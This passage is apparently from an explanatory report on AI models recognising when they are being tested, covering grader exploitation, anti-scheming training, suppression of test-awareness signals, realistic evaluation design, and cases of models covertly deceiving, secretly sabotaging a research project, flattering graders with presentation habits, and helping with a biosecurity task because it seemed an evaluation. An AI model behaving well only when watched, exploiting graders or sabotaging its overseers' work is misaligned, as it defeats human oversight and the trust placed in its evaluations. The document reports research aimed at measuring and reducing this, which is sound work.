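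Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed a stronger pattern. Anthropic studied another version of this model and found that its awareness of graders increased during training, mainly in coding environments where the grader was another AI model that looked easy to exploit. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's summary of the results, reports that in those environments the rate of hidden awareness was about 24% and the rate of exploitation about 6%. Awareness was low in real coding sessions at Anthropic.

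These measurements are still crude. Anthropic compared three ways of detecting whether Mythos 5 thought it was being tested: asking it afterwards, translating its internal activity into words, and comparing that activity with known patterns. All three could distinguish tests from real sessions, but their results agreed only weakly on which tests the model had recognised.

### Does awareness change what models do?

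OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) provides the clearest evidence that an agent can tell the difference. OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. In more than 180 test environments, this cut the rate of covert actions (deliberately withholding or distorting relevant information) from 13% to 0.4%. But the training also made models more aware of being tested. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed thoughts about testing from a model's written reasoning, and decreased when they added such thoughts.

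On conversations that resembled real use, the training reduced deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%. The two tests measure different things, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but we should expect some such difference if part of the improvement depended on recognising tests. OpenAI also found that ordinary RL for capability, unrelated to deception, made models more aware of being tested.

Anthropic suppressed internal signals of test awareness in an earlier version of Opus 4.8. Misconduct, such as deception and leaving out important facts, increased moderately. Suppressing unrelated signals, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving, also increased misconduct, though generally by less. The edits also made the model's writing worse, so some of the increase may have come from general damage to the model.

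With Mythos 5, Anthropic used a tenth of the strength, which barely affected the quality of the writing. At that strength, only one of the three test-awareness signals had a clear effect. When the edited model misbehaved, it often noted a concern in its reasoning and then ignored it in its answer. Awareness of a test may therefore help a model act on problems it would have noticed anyway.

Suppressing the model's awareness of graders had little effect on its code but changed how it presented the code. It became less likely to label minor decisions as judgement calls, draw attention to its good conduct or say that it had followed instructions. Its reward in training also fell, which suggests that the graders had been rewarding these habits. This is good evidence that grader awareness affected the model's behaviour, but not that the model was hiding a harmful goal.

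Suspecting a test doesn't always improve behaviour. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put models in a fictional research project that the models had reason to object to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro said in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the project in 7 of those 12 runs (58%) and in 4 of the other 8 (50%).

If the agent behaved well only when it thought it was being tested, it should have sabotaged the project less often in the first group. But the comparison is weak because there were so few runs, and the model may have suspected a test in the other runs without saying so. Suspicion can even make a model more willing to do something dangerous. Anthropic reports that a version of Mythos 5 that wasn't trained to refuse harmful requests justified helping with a biosecurity task partly by saying that the task was an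 evaluation.

### Making the simulation more like reality

If agents recognise simulations by their flaws, developers can remove some of the flaws. Anthropic built some of its tests for Opus 4.8 from real coding sessions and measured signs of test awareness in the model's internal activity. About 30% of these tests scored no higher than the median real session, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the scores couldn't be used to tell the two apart. Tests not based on coding sessions scored considerably higher, so realism reduced the difference between tests and real sessions but didn't eliminate it.

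In a further experiment on the Mythos 5 variant, Anthropic rewrote training prompts to look more like real requests. The model's presentation habits became less common, but its awareness of graders fell only modestly, so those habits must have depended partly on other features of the prompts. A developer who measured only awareness would have underestimated how much the rewriting helped.

Varied environments could also help by ensuring that no single flaw identifies every simulation. For example, leaves might repeat in one virtual orchard, shadows might be missing in another, and birds might never land in a third. To behave well only in simulations, an agent would then have to learn many cues or a general concept of simulation. But variety doesn't remove a cue that every orchard shares, such as a grader.

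There may also be a limit to how natural some tests can look. When Anthropic had another model rate its test scenarios for suspiciousness, Mythos 5 showed more awareness of being tested in the more suspicious ones. In one of those, an agent finds a note from an earlier copy of itself explaining how to undermine the security of the machine they run on. A real note like that would probably look like a test too. Models' behaviour in the test is still a reasonable guide to what they would do in a real emergency if they would be equally suspicious there, but not if real emergencies look more ordinary. Anthropic doesn't have enough records of comparable real situations to tell which is true.
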